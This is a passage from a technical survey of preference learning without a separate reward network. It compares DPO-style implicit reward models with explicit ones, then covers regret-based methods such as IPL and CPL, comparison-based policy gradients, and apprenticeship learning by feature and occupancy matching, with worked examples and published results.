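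A small experiment produced this reversal even when all the parameters could change. The researchers trained four language models to prefer agreement with a statement ("A truthful reply is yes") to disagreement ("My judgement: no"). Both kinds of reward model ranked the original answers perfectly, including on new prompts. When the answers were paraphrased, with phrases such as "My response would be certainly" and "I lean toward nope", the explicit models still scored 100% on new prompts, but the implicit ones scored 1.9%. The exact figure probably depends partly on the phrases chosen, since the paraphrased agreements begin with "My", as did two of the four rejected answers used in training. That would still be another case of the score depending on a particular word.

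Two other differences between the models don't explain the gap. An implicit reward uses the internal vectors at every token, while an explicit one normally uses only the vector at the last token, so the team trained an explicit model on the average of the vectors over all tokens. The implicit reward also uses a reference policy, so they trained an implicit model without one. The pattern of results stayed the same in both cases.

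Implicit rewards seem to do worse because their score is built from the probabilities of the response's own words, not simply because it comes from a probability. The team also tested a third kind of reward model, which asks a language model whether the response is correct and takes the probability of "Yes" as the reward. After training on UltraFeedback, it scored 71.4% on new pairs and 66.6% on average across the paraphrases and translations, compared with 64.6% and 60.2% for implicit rewards.

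This account doesn't explain why implicit rewards did better on code and on some of the mathematics, and Razin and colleagues leave that question open.

### The Hamiltonian-cycle experiment

A rival explanation relies on the generation-verification gap, the idea that judging a response is easier than writing one. Raising a response's implicit reward also raises the model's probability of generating it, so an implicit reward model might judge badly because it also has to learn to write good responses.

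Razin and colleagues tested this with Hamiltonian cycles, routes through a network of points that visit every point once and return to the start. Checking a proposed route is easy, but computer scientists believe that finding one is hard in general. The team generated 1,000 training graphs and 200 test graphs, each with at least one Hamiltonian cycle. In the simplest version, each graph had ten points. The chosen response listed the points in an order that formed a Hamiltonian cycle, and the rejected response listed them in one that did not. The researchers trained both kinds of reward model from Pythia-1B.

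On the test graphs, the implicit model scored 99.3% and the explicit one 98.0%. The researchers then had the implicit model write one route for each training and test graph, and none of the routes was a correct cycle.

An implicit reward depends on the factor by which a response's probability has changed, and a tiny probability can grow by a large factor and stay tiny. The team proves that an implicit reward model can score every correct response at least δ above every incorrect one even if the total probability of correct responses grows by no more than a factor of exp(δ/β). At β = 0.01, the value in the experiment, a margin of 0.01 needs a factor of at most 2.7. A ten-point graph with one cycle has about 3.6 million possible orderings, and 20 of them trace that cycle, so a model that picked orderings at random would be right about once in 181,000 attempts. Multiplying that chance by 2.7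 gives about once in 67,000. The model would still almost never generate a correct ordering, but it could rank every pair correctly.

The experiment rules out the claim that an implicit reward model must learn to generate good responses before it can judge them. Swamy and colleagues' related hypothesis about why RLHF's final policies are often better than DPO's remains open, because it concerns the quality of the responses those policies generate. Razin and colleagues accept that a generation-verification gap may contribute to that difference, and suggest reliance on particular words as another cause. By their own explanation, the task also favours implicit reward models, since the training and test responses use the same ten numbers and there are no synonyms to confuse the models.

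### Accuracy in other comparisons

Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) made the first systematic comparison in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*. They trained both kinds of scorer from three language models on three preference datasets, then tested each on five datasets not used in its training. The explicit model was more accurate in 52% of comparisons on new pairs from the training dataset, and in over 90% on the other datasets. Across all settings with a shift in the data, the implicit reward was 3 percentage points less accurate on average and 7 points less at worst. In a typical case, with Gemma 2B trained on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, both scorers reached 70.8% accuracy on new pairs from that dataset, but on other datasets the explicit one averaged 64.1% and the implicit one 59.7%.

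The gap has the same direction in these results as in the controlled study, but it does not appear in the same place. With UltraFeedback, Lin and colleagues found a gap of at most 3 points on familiar pairs, compared with more than 10 in the later study. The amount of data may explain much of this difference. Lin and colleagues trained on roughly 100,000 examples, while the later study used 2,000, and Shi and colleagues had found that explicit models gain an advantage as preference data become scarce.

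The two studies' results also differ on mathematics and code. Lin and colleagues tested Gemma 2B on *RewardBench*'s reasoning section, which combines the two subjects. The explicit model scored 83.0% and the implicit model 71.7% after training on UltraFeedback. After training on conversations from Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between two models' answers, the implicit model scored higher, at 73.6% to 62.0%. I would not count on implicit rewards to do better at mathematics and code, since the training set changed which model scored higher.

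*RM-Bench* (2024) compared 13-billion-parameter Tülu models trained on the same four preference datasets, either as explicit reward models or with DPO. Contrary to the usual pattern, the DPO models were more accurate for all four datasets, by 2.0 to 5.3 points. Their accuracy fell by 6 to 14 points when the reference policy was left out of the score. This doesn't conflict with the controlled study, where the implicit model without a reference policy had been trained that way from the start. *RM-Bench* emphasises subtle errors, and many code pairs in *RewardBench* differ by only a token or two. A score built from individual tokens might suit such pairs, although none of these comparisons isolates that factor.

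Explicit models again do better on a more recent benchmark, *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026). It has four acceptable responses, in different styles, to each of 1,097 tasks, and prompts that each call for one of the four. For a question about armed robbery, one prompt asks for a definition to use in legal documents and another for an explanation to give teenagers at a safety workshop. The explicit Tülu 3 reward model, with 8 billion parameters, picked the better-suited response in 62.7% of pairs, compared with 55.4% for the DPO model of the same size and family. When choosing among all four responses, the explicit model picked the best one 39.3% of the time and the DPO model 31.1%, where guessing would give 25%.

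Zhou and Li used models that other developers had already released, so the implicit and explicit scorers differ in training data as well as in type. Their result shows what a developer can expect from these models, but not how much of the gap comes from how the score is computed. The explicit scorers also have plenty of room for improvement, since the best reached only 70.0% on pairs.

### Inspection, reuse and correction

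Developers can test a separate reward model for faults before training a policy on it. Zang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Auditor*, tested 26 reward models by altering prompts and responses in ten ways, including adding typing errors, substituting synonyms and translating the text. They measured how much confidence each model lost in the preferred response. Nearly all the models were explicit or generative scorers, and synonyms and translation reduced their confidence the most. One of the few DPO models, Tülu 2 with 13 billion parameters, showed no significant loss from any of the changes. An individual implicit scorer can therefore be more robust than many explicit ones, regardless of how the two types compare on average.

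These checks also predict problems in later policy training. Zang and colleagues used ten of the reward models to train policies with PPO, once in a clean setting and once with altered prompts and responses. The worse a reward model did in the audit, the more the alterations hurt its policy, with a rank correlation of −0.88. The correlation is probably somewhat inflated, because the team picked five low-risk and five high-risk models and left out those in between.

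Developers can run the same tests on an implicit reward, but only after they have trained the policy, because the score and the policy are the same network. They can therefore find a fault before releasing the model, but only after the policy has learned it.

The implicit reward makes it easy to see which words contribute most to a response's score, because it is a sum of contributions from individual tokens. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) gives each contribution as β times the log of the token's probability ratio. If β = 0.1 and training has made the three tokens of a response 2, 5 and 1 times as likely, they contribute 0.07, 0.16 and 0, for a total of 0.23. But the tokens that contribute most can change during training. *Se-DPO* (2026) found only limited overlap between the top fifth of tokens at earlier checkpoints and the top fifth at the end. *Unleashing Implicit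 Rewards* (2026) describes another problem with using the running total to judge the steps of a solution. In one common version of this approach, training fits only the whole response's total to whether the final answer is right, so the partial totals are not guaranteed to mean anything.

Both implicit and explicit rewards can be reused. An implicit reward can rank responses from any policy if the developer keeps the trained model and its reference policy and runs each response through both. It can also help choose training data. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) selects preference pairs by the difference between the implicit rewards of the two responses.

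An experiment by Lin and colleagues shows how a weaker judge limits further training. They started with a Gemma 2B policy trained by DPO and had it write eight responses to each new prompt. Either an explicit reward model or the policy's own implicit reward then picked the best and worst responses as a new training pair. The initial policy won 10.1% of its comparisons with GPT-4 on AlpacaEval, after a correction for length. Two rounds of training raised this to 13.9% with the explicit reward model and to 11.1% with the implicit reward, which therefore produced only about a quarter as much improvement.

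Changes to DPO that improve the policy can also make it a less accurate judge. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) compared several variants on preference pairs from familiar and unfamiliar datasets. Accuracy dropped most for two variants that counter likelihood displacement: DPO with an added fine-tuning term, and DPOP, which penalises falls in the probability of preferred responses.

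The main advantage of a separate reward model is that developers can correct its errors before they affect a policy. The most accurate explicit model in *RM-Bench* chose the right answer only 46.6% of the time when the wrong one was longer or more elaborately formatted. A developer who discovers this can add training pairs in which a plain correct answer is preferred to a polished wrong one, then retrain the model and test it again. The developer can just as easily subtract a penalty for length or combine several reward models.

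With DPO, any change to the score is a change to the policy. To correct the score, the developer has to alter the preference pairs or the loss, then retrain the policy to see whether the correction worked. The developer could instead freeze the DPO model, adjust its scores from outside and train a second policy on the adjusted scores. This works, but it is the two-stage method with a DPO model in place of the explicit reward model.

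## Preference learning for control tasks without a reward network

In the comparisons so far, a person chose between two complete responses to the same prompt. A robot takes many actions in a row, and each one changes the situation, or *state*, in which it acts next. People usually judge short clips of this behaviour, called *segments*, which may start in different states. DPO's derivation doesn't cover this case, because its normalising term cancels only when both options start in the same state. Its formula for the best policy also assumes that the policy alone determines the outcome, which is false if a gust of wind or a slipping wheel can also affect it.

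### Summed reward and regret

In an example corridor of squares with a goal at one end, every step has a reward of −1, and the task ends when the agent reaches the goal. Two segments each start five squares from the goal and last two steps. In the first, the agent moves towards the goal and ends three squares from it. In the second, the agent moves away and ends seven squares from it.

- The *return* is the sum of the rewards from some point onwards. Designers often multiply a reward that arrives t steps later by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is at most 1. Here γ = 1.
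- The *value function* V(s) is the expected return from state s under a given policy. Under the best policy, the value five squares from the goal is −5.
- The *Q-function* Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. Five squares from the goal, it is −1 − 4 = −5 for a step towards the goal and −1 − 6 = −7 for a step away.
- The *advantage* A(s, a) is Q(s, a) − V(s), which is 0 for the step towards the goal and −2 for the step away.
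- The *regret* of a segment is minus the sum of its advantages under the best policy. It is 0 for the first segment and 4 for the second.

*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) uses a similar example to question the usual model of human choice. Christiano and colleagues, like most later researchers, assumed that people compare the sum of rewards in each segment, or *partial return*. Both segments here have a partial return of −2, so this model predicts an even split. The regret model, which makes the probability of a choice a logistic function of the difference in regret, predicts that people choose the first segment 98% of the time.

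The two models also treat luck differently. Buying a winning lottery ticket has a high summed reward, but it also has positive regret because it was a poor decision on average.

To test whether the regret model or the partial return model fits people's preferences better, Knox and colleagues built a game in which a van crosses a grid to make a delivery. They taught online workers the rules and rewards, then asked them to compare segments. After excluding people who had misunderstood the task, the team had 1,812 preferences from 50 people. The regret model fit better, but neither model predicted individual answers closely. The average loss on held-out answers was 0.57 for regret, 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for guessing, which correspond to typical probabilities of roughly 57%, 54% and 50% for the answers people gave.

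With samples of about 18 to 90 preferences, the regret model led to near-optimal driving more often than the partial return model, but with 180 or more, both always did. The team had collected some of the data specifically to help the partial return model, and without those data it did worse than random driving. The evidence comes from one game, which had no chance events and whose rewards the participants already knew. The regret model assumes that raters can recognise good behaviour, so it may not describe the preferences of those who can't.

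Regret also has a theoretical advantage over partial return. Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons by regret always identify the optimal policies. With partial return, even unlimited comparisons can't reveal which policy people want. For example, if 2 is added to every reward in the corridor, each step earns +1 and the best policy becomes to avoid the goal and walk forever, yet the summed rewards of equally long segments still differ by the same amounts. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) explains that partial return remains appealing because it makes learning a reward simpler and a large body of research builds on it.

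### Inverse Preference Learning

Hejna and Sadigh (2023), in *Inverse Preference Learning*, keep the partial return model but remove the reward network. A two-stage method for robots typically trains a reward network, then a Q-function for that reward, then a policy. But a Q-function already contains the reward. By the Bellman equation, Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · E[V(s′)], where s′ is the next state. Rearranging it gives the *inverse soft-Bellman operator*:

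r_Q(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ · E[V(s′)]

In the corridor, a step towards the goal from five squares away has a Q-value of −5 and leads to a state with value −4, so the implied reward is −1. A step away has a Q-value of −7 and leads to a state with value −6, which again implies −1. For a fixed policy, every Q-function corresponds to exactly one reward function. ("Soft" refers to values that include a bonus for randomness or a penalty for leaving a reference policy.)

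Inverse Preference Learning (IPL) sums the implied rewards of each segment, puts these sums into the Bradley-Terry model, and adjusts Q until the predictions match people's choices. V might still describe a poor policy, so IPL alternates between fitting Q to the preferences and moving V towards the value of the best policy. The second step comes from an existing offline reinforcement learning algorithm, which learns from recorded behaviour without trying new actions. The final policy copies recorded actions, giving more weight to those with a high advantage.

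IPL also needs a penalty on the squares of the implied rewards. Adding 1 to every reward leaves the preferences between equally long segments unchanged, but at γ = 0.99 it adds 100 to every Q-value in a task that never ends. Without the penalty, the Q-values can keep growing. When Hejna and Sadigh removed it, the score on one hopping-robot dataset fell from 74 to 10. They prove that, with a suitable penalty and an algorithm that finds optimal policies, IPL reaches the optimal policy for the penalised reward that best fits the preferences. An ideal two-stage method with the same penalty would also reach that policy.

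The IPL experiments used eight datasets of human preferences, four for hopping and walking robots and four for robot arms. All the methods in the table trained their policies with implicit Q-learning (IQL), an offline algorithm. The baselines first fitted one of three reward networks: a plain network that scores each step, a recurrent network (LSTM) that also considers earlier steps, or the larger Preference Transformer. The table averages the published scores over the eight datasets.

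| Method | Parameters | Average score | Average standard deviation between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference Transformer | 2,942,218 | 79.2 | 9.1 |
| LSTM reward | 508,746 | 69.8 | 13.9 |
| Plain reward network, retuned | 348,426 | 83.7 | 8.2 |
| IPL | 278,537 | 79.2 | 4.8 |

IPL matched the Preference Transformer's average with less than a tenth of the parameters. It scored higher than the plain reward network on two datasets, up to three points lower on four, and clearly lower on two. Hejna and Sadigh had tuned the reward network carefully and given it the same data augmentation as IPL. An earlier team's version had averaged only 68, so how well the baseline was implemented mattered more than the choice between the two methods. IPL used only a fifth fewer parameters than the plain network. When both methods were limited to about 14,000 parameters, however, the reward network fitted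 the data poorly and IPL did better.

Hejna and Sadigh acknowledge that training can be unstable. One Q-function has to fit the preferences and the best policy at the same time, so the implied reward and the policy both keep changing. Scores often peaked before training ended, and a developer who can't measure the true reward would struggle to know when to stop.

### Contrastive Preference Learning

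With the regret model, a method can do without a value function as well. Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, give the agent a bonus for randomness, so that it maximises the expected discounted sum of r(s, a) − α log π(a|s), where α sets the size of the bonus. The best policy in each state then has the same form as in DPO's derivation, with Q* in place of the reward and no reference policy:

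π*(a|s) = exp(Q*(s, a)/α) / Σ_b exp(Q*(s, b)/α)

The sum runs over all actions b, and α times its logarithm is V*(s). The right-hand side therefore equals exp((Q*(s, a) − V*(s))/α), which gives

A*(s, a) = α log π*(a|s)

The advantage has already had the normalising term subtracted, so, unlike in DPO, the segments can start in different states. Substituting the policy being trained, π_θ, into the regret model gives the loss of Contrastive Preference Learning (CPL):

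−log σ( Σ_chosen γᵗ α log π_θ(a_t|s_t) − Σ_rejected γᵗ α log π_θ(a_t|s_t) )

For example, suppose a policy steps towards the goal with probability 0.8 and away with probability 0.2, and α = γ = 1. The first corridor segment scores 2 · ln 0.8 = −0.45 and the second scores 2 · ln 0.2 = −3.22. These scores give a 94% probability that a person prefers the first segment. The calculation uses only the probabilities of recorded actions, so CPL can be trained like an ordinary classifier.

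CPL recovers the optimal policy if it has unlimited preferences that follow the regret model and its policy class contains the optimal policy. With any amount of data, the trained policy π_θ is optimal for the reward α log π_θ(a|s), so CPL still learns an implicit reward. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025) uses a version with a reference policy, in which the advantage is α log(π*/π_ref). DPO is the special case in which each segment is a single action and both segments start in the same state.

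With limited data, CPL, like DPO, can favour actions missing from the data. Hejna and colleagues counter this by multiplying the rejected segment's score by a factor below 1, which favours policies that make all the recorded actions more likely.

The main tests of CPL used six simulated robot-arm tasks. Policies trained to about a 50% success rate each generated 2,500 episodes, and the preference labels compared 64-step segments of these episodes. The main baseline, P-IQL, fits a reward network and then trains a policy with IQL. With one comparison for every two segments, CPL beat the earlier methods on five of the six tasks when the policy received the state directly. When the policy received camera images instead, CPL and P-IQL did about equally well on most tasks. With a label for every possible pair of segments, CPL beat P-IQL on four of the image tasks and tied on a fifth. CPL used 2.1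 million parameters and trained in 10.2 hours, while P-IQL used 9.6 million and took 16.5 hours.

These tests favour CPL somewhat, because a program generated the labels from estimated regret, as CPL assumes. Results with human preferences were mixed. The four walking and hopping datasets had only 100 or 500 labels each, so Hejna and colleagues first trained a network to predict choices between whole segments and used it to label more pairs. On one hopping dataset, CPL scored 109 and P-IQL scored 89, but on one walking dataset, CPL scored 48 and P-IQL scored 72. A single person had labelled that walking dataset by following preset rules, which may not have matched regret. CPL also assumes that the designer knows how much the raters discount the future.

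Other researchers have since extended direct preference training to harder conditions. *RoDiF* (2026), for example, uses partly corrupted human feedback to fine-tune diffusion policies, which produce actions by gradually removing noise.

### Mistaking an advantage for a reward

If people choose by regret but a designer assumes partial return, the resulting "reward model" estimates the optimal advantage. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) shows that this mistake would be harmless if the estimate were exact. In every state, the best action has an advantage of 0 and every other action has a negative advantage, so the highest possible total is 0, and only optimal actions achieve it. The advantage is also easier to learn from than the original reward, because it shows immediately which action is best.

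An estimated advantage can be less safe to use as a reward. Suppose the model overestimates every advantage in the corridor by 1.1, an error that comparing segments of equal length can't reveal. A step towards the goal now scores 1.1 and a step away scores −0.9. An agent that treats these scores as rewards gains 0.2 each time it steps away and back, so it does this forever and never reaches the goal. Taking the highest-scoring action in each state would still lead it straight there.

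Knox and colleagues predicted that positive loops like this one would make a reward-maximising agent avoid ending the task, and that it would try to end the task if every loop had a negative total. They compared the two ways of using the estimate in 1,080 runs on small grid worlds. Performance differed in only 75 runs, and in 73 of those the difference was in the predicted direction. Adding segments that continue after the task has ended, with no further reward, brought the best score in each state closer to 0 and reduced the problem but did not remove it.

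The same argument leads to a different interpretation of RLHF for chatbots. A conversation has many turns, but developers usually train the model to maximise the score of each reply on its own. If the score is a reward, this ignores the effect of a reply on later turns. If people choose by regret, the score is an advantage and already includes that effect, so maximising it one reply at a time is correct. Knox and colleagues point out that the algorithm is the same under either interpretation. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) acknowledges their result that maximising a learned advantage can give an equivalent optimal policy, but uses CPL to avoid the reinforcement learning stage.

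In *PAWS*, Taranovic, Celik and colleagues (2026) identify another mismatch in two-stage methods, which learn from preferences between whole segments but train the policy with scores for single steps. These single-step scores can be unreliable. *PAWS* instead trains the policy with advantages for whole segments, and it outperformed earlier methods on simulated robot tasks.

### Policy gradients from comparisons

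A designer can also skip the formula that links rewards to optimal policies and ask people whether a small change improves the current policy. Zhang and Ying (2024), in *Zeroth-Order Policy Gradient for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference*, do this with a method called ZPG, which repeats four steps:

1. Add a small random change to the policy's parameters.
2. Run the original and changed policies to collect pairs of *trajectories*, or complete runs.
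3. Ask a panel of raters about each pair, and convert the share who prefer the changed policy's trajectory into a difference in return.
4. Average these differences to estimate the change in the policy's value, then move the parameters along the random change if the value rose, or in the opposite direction if it fell.

The third step needs a known *link function*, the rule that turns a difference in return into a probability of choice. Under the Bradley-Terry model, if 600 of 1,000 raters prefer the changed policy's trajectory, the estimated difference is ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. The method still assumes that each trajectory has a return, but the return need not be a sum of rewards for individual steps. ZPG can handle chance events because it averages over many trajectories.

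Zhang and Ying prove that ZPG approaches a policy whose value barely changes when its parameters change slightly, though a very different policy might be better. Their upper bound on the number of answers needed grows as d⁸H³/ε⁵, apart from a logarithmic factor, where d is the number of parameters, H is the number of steps in a trajectory, and ε is the largest squared size allowed for the remaining gradient. Doubling d therefore multiplies the bound by about 256.

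The ZPG experiment used a five-by-five grid in which the agent moved in the opposite direction to its chosen action 40% of the time. Each update used 1,000 pairs of trajectories and 1,000 simulated raters per pair, for a total of one million answers. ZPG's final policy averaged a return of 1.94, compared with 1.80 for a reward model with PPO, 1.71 for online DPO and −4.13 for ordinary DPO. Its lead over the reward model is small for a method that requires so many answers, and ZPG's performance fluctuated more during training.

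The link function is another weak point because nobody knows the true one for people. In *Sign-SZPO* (2025), Zhang and Ying therefore use only which policy wins the majority vote. If most raters prefer the changed policy, the method moves the parameters in the direction of the change. Otherwise, it moves them in the opposite direction. The method assumes only that raters are more likely to prefer the better option when the difference in return is larger, along with some smoothness and symmetry conditions.

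A majority vote can favour the worse policy. Suppose one policy always earns 1, while another earns 10 a fifth of the time and 0 otherwise. The second has the higher average, 2, but loses four-fifths of single comparisons if raters reliably pick the higher return. Asking raters to compare batches of trajectories reduces this problem, but people may find it hard to estimate the average return of a large batch.

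Zhang and Ying tested the methods on two simulated robots, with one comparison per update. The simulated raters followed either the logistic link function that the other methods assumed or a linear one. The table gives the final average returns.

| Method | HalfCheetah, logistic | HalfCheetah, linear | Hopper, logistic | Hopper, linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZPG | 1,734 | 1,346 | 3,079 | 2,831 |
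| Sign-SZPO | 1,589 | 1,542 | 3,055 | 3,006 |
| Online DPO | 537 | 305 | 1,250 | 1,213 |
| Reward model with PPO | 9 | −37 | 195 | 195 |

When its assumed link was wrong, ZPG lost 388 points on one robot and 248 on the other, while Sign-SZPO lost about 50 on each. The policy trained with the reward model ended up worse than the copied expert behaviour that every method started from, so this reward-model baseline may be a poor indication of how well-tuned RLHF would compare.

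ZPG and Sign-SZPO search by trying random changes, which becomes slow for large networks. *SP3O* (Assmus, Zhang and Ying, 2026) instead calculates a gradient from comparisons of short segments. It converts the raters' answers into estimated differences between segments, then makes the actions in the better segments more likely, limiting the size of each update as PPO does. It needs no reward model or value network.

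*SP3O* uses a preference model that falls between partial return and regret. In this model, raters judge a segment by its rewards plus the future return they expect from the policy they are watching, so they don't need to know the optimal policy. In the corridor, they prefer the segment that ends nearer the goal if they expect the agent to get there sooner. Unlike regret, this model doesn't subtract the value of the starting state, so a segment that starts next to the goal can look better than one that starts far away, even if the agent acts perfectly in both.

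For the same viewing time, longer segments mean fewer comparisons, but shorter ones make the result depend more on the raters' forecasts. In a test with HalfCheetah, the best segment length increased with the amount of material raters could view, as the theory predicts. On three simulated robots, *SP3O* with at least one of the segment lengths tested outperformed online DPO, ZPG and a related method, P3O, on the longest tasks. In a language-model test on reducing toxic text, it outperformed online DPO and did about as well as P3O.

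The robot tests used far more feedback than people could easily give. For a 1,000-step task with 20-step segments, each update used 2,250 pairs with 50 simulated answers per pair, or 112,500 answers. Training lasted 100 updates. The simulated raters also based their forecasts on the rewards that actually followed each segment. Assmus and colleagues suggest replacing some human answers with AI feedback or a trained preference model, but they warn that a preference model could bring back the problems of a reward model.

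## Matching demonstrations under every candidate reward

Demonstrations usually don't reveal which reward the demonstrator was pursuing, but an agent can sometimes do well without knowing it. If the agent behaves enough like the demonstrator, the two earn nearly the same return under every reward the designer considers possible, including the true one. The methods below differ mainly in how they define similar behaviour.

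### Feature expectations

Suppose that a designer describes each state by a list of features, which are numbers between 0 and 1. For a delivery robot, one feature might record whether it is on the pavement and another whether it is moving at full speed. The *feature expectations* of a policy π are the expected discounted totals of these features:

μ(π) = E[φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + …]

Here φ(s) is the list of feature values in state s, and γ is the discount factor. If the reward is a weighted sum of the features, w · φ(s), then a policy's expected return is w · μ(π). Two policies with the same feature expectations μ(π) therefore have the same expected return, whatever the weights.

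Abbeel and Ng extend this to policies that match only approximately. Let μ_E be the expert's feature expectations, and let the agent's lie within a distance ε of them. For any weights w of length at most 1,

|w · μ_E − w · μ(π)| = |w · (μ_E − μ(π))| ≤ ‖w‖ · ‖μ_E − μ(π)‖ ≤ ε

The first inequality is the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, and the second uses the limits on the two lengths. The agent's shortfall is therefore at most ε for every such reward. The argument does not assume that the expert acts optimally.

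Suppose the expert's feature expectations are (3, 1) and the agent's are (2.9, 1.1). The distance between them is √(0.1² + 0.1²), or 0.14.

| Weights | Expert's return | Agent's return | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 3.00 | 2.90 | 0.10 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0.00 |
| (0, 1) | 1.00 | 1.10 | −0.10 |
| (0.71, −0.71) | 1.41 | 1.27 | 0.14 |

The last row is the worst case, because its weights point in the direction in which the agent differs from the expert.

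Suppose people also care whether the robot scrapes parked cars, which neither feature measures. The expert never scrapes one, while the agent's discounted total of scrapes is 5. If the true weights are 0.5 and 0 on the two tracked features and −0.5 on scrapes, the expert earns 1.5 and the agent earns −1.05. The agent falls short by 2.55, even though it matches the expert to within 0.14 on both tracked features.

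Abbeel and Ng note that the extra loss is at most proportional to the largest reward that the features miss in any one state. The loss can still be large over a long task, because the missed reward adds up across steps. With γ = 0.9, missing up to 0.5 per step can change each policy's return by up to 5, and so widen the gap between two policies by up to 10.

To find a matching policy, Abbeel and Ng's algorithm tries one reward after another. In each round it picks the weights under which the expert outperforms every policy found so far by the largest margin, then computes the best policy for that reward and adds it to the list. It stops when no weights give the expert a margin of more than ε over every policy on the list. Some mixture of these policies then has feature expectations within ε of the expert's. To follow the mixture, the agent draws one policy at random at the start of each run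 and keeps to it.

A mixture may not look much like the expert. A robot that follows a policy with expectations (5, 0) a third of the time and one with (2, 1.5) otherwise matches (3, 1) exactly, but it never behaves on a single run as the expert does on average. This doesn't change the expected reward if the reward is linear in the features, but someone who values consistency has a reward that is not linear in those features.

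With 15 features and γ = 0.9, Abbeel and Ng's bound requires about 19,000 demonstrations to bring the shortfall below a tenth of the largest possible return with 95% probability. In practice, they needed far fewer. One of them drove a simulated car for two minutes in each of five styles, and the algorithm reproduced all five. In the "nasty" style, which meant hitting as many cars as possible, the demonstrator was in collision about 12% of the time and the learned policy about 13%. The recovered weights mostly made sense, with a positive weight on collisions for the nasty style, but the guarantee covers only the policy's return.

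### A game that lets the agent do better

The bound limits how much better the agent can do than the demonstrator, as well as how much worse, so an agent that matches a bad driver drives badly. Syed and Schapire (2007), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, remove the upper limit by assuming that the designer knows whether more of each feature is good or bad, other things being equal. They reverse the signs of the bad features so that all the weights can be zero or positive, and scale the weights to add up to 1.

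They then set up a game between the agent, which chooses a policy, and an opponent, which chooses the weights. The agent tries to maximise its lead over the expert and the opponent tries to minimise it:

v* = max over π of min over w of [w · μ(π) − w · μ_E]

The value v* is never negative. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, it stays the same if the opponent chooses the weights first. The agent can then respond with the best policy for those weights, which is at least as good as the expert's. Syed and Schapire's algorithm finds a policy whose return is at least the expert's plus v*, minus a small error.

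Suppose both of the robot's features are known to be good and some policy reaches (4, 1.5). It beats the expert's (3, 1) by 1 if only the first feature counts, by 0.5 if only the second does, and by something in between for any other weights. The agent therefore gains at least 0.5 without learning the weights. Abbeel and Ng's method would reject this policy because it lies 1.1 away from the expert. A designer who is unsure whether full speed is good can include that feature twice, once with its sign reversed. The policy (4, 1.5) then loses 0.5 in the worst case. Doing this for every feature forces v* to zero, and the agent goes back to imitating the expert.

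The algorithm starts with equal weights. In each round it computes the best policy for the current weights, then shifts weight towards the features on which that policy does worst relative to the expert. The final policy is an equal mixture of the policies from all rounds. The number of rounds grows with the logarithm of the number of features, much more slowly than for Abbeel and Ng's algorithm.

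Syed and Schapire compared the two algorithms in a driving simulator with features for speed, collisions and leaving the road.

| Driver | Speed | Collisions per second | Off-road events per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast demonstrator | Fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| Agent matching the fast demonstrator | Fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| Game-playing agent, fast demonstrator | Fast | 0.5 | 0 |
| Bad demonstrator | Slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
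| Agent matching the bad demonstrator | Slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| Game-playing agent, bad demonstrator | Medium | 0 | 0 |
| Game-playing agent, no demonstrator | Medium | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, Syed and Schapire replaced the expert's feature expectations with zeros, so the agent had only the features and their signs. It drove as well as the agent that had watched the bad demonstrator, so the improvement over that demonstrator evidently came from what the designer already knew about driving. The fast demonstrator did affect the result, partly for the worse. The agent had to at least match the demonstrator's speed, so it drove fast, and it hit other cars about once every two seconds.

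The guaranteed margin, v*, is positive only if some policy beats the expert on every feature. If the expert trades speed against safety as efficiently as possible, no such policy exists and v* is zero.

### Why copying actions can fail

Behavioural cloning copies demonstrations directly and needs no features or simulator. But the agent's mistakes can take it to states the expert never visited, where it has no demonstrations to copy.

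Suppose an agent makes a mistake on one step in 10,000, and after a mistake it earns nothing for the rest of the task. In a task of 100 steps, it loses about 0.5 steps' worth of reward on average. In a task of 1,000 steps, it loses about 48, so the loss is nearly a hundred times as large when the task is ten times as long. *On Value Discrepancy of Imitation Learning* (2019) gives the equivalent bound for discounted rewards. The loss is at most the average disagreement with the expert times 2R/(1 − γ)², where R is the largest reward for one step and γ is the discount factor.

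*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) calls this *error compounding* and proves that, without further assumptions, no algorithm avoids the quadratic growth in the worst case, even if it can query the expert during training. The proof uses an environment designed to make errors hard to correct, unlike a road with wide lanes, where a driver can easily correct a small steering error. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) suggests that the observed advantage of interactive methods may come from something other than task length, such as what the policy class can represent.

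In Abbeel and Ng's experiments on a large grid, their algorithm came close to the expert's performance after a few demonstrations, while copying the expert's actions needed far more. Their agent also had a model of the environment, so it could work out what to do in states the expert never visited, where a policy trained by copying has no examples to follow.

### Occupancy measures and GAIL

Feature matching is only as good as the features. Its extreme version treats every state-action pair as a separate feature. The *occupancy measure* ρ_π(s, a) is the expected number of times that policy π takes action a in state s, with a visit at step t weighted by γᵗ. With γ = 0.9, an agent that repeats one action in one state forever has an occupancy of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 for that pair and 0 for all others.

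A policy's expected return under any reward r(s, a) is the sum of ρ_π(s, a) · r(s, a) over all states and actions, where ρ_π is the policy's occupancy measure. Policies with equal occupancy measures therefore have equal expected returns under every such reward. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, the expected returns of two policies differ by at most the sum of the absolute differences between their occupancy measures. The designer no longer has to choose features, but the state must still include whatever people care about. For example, a robot whose state omits parked cars could match the demonstrator's occupancy measure exactly and still scrape the cars.

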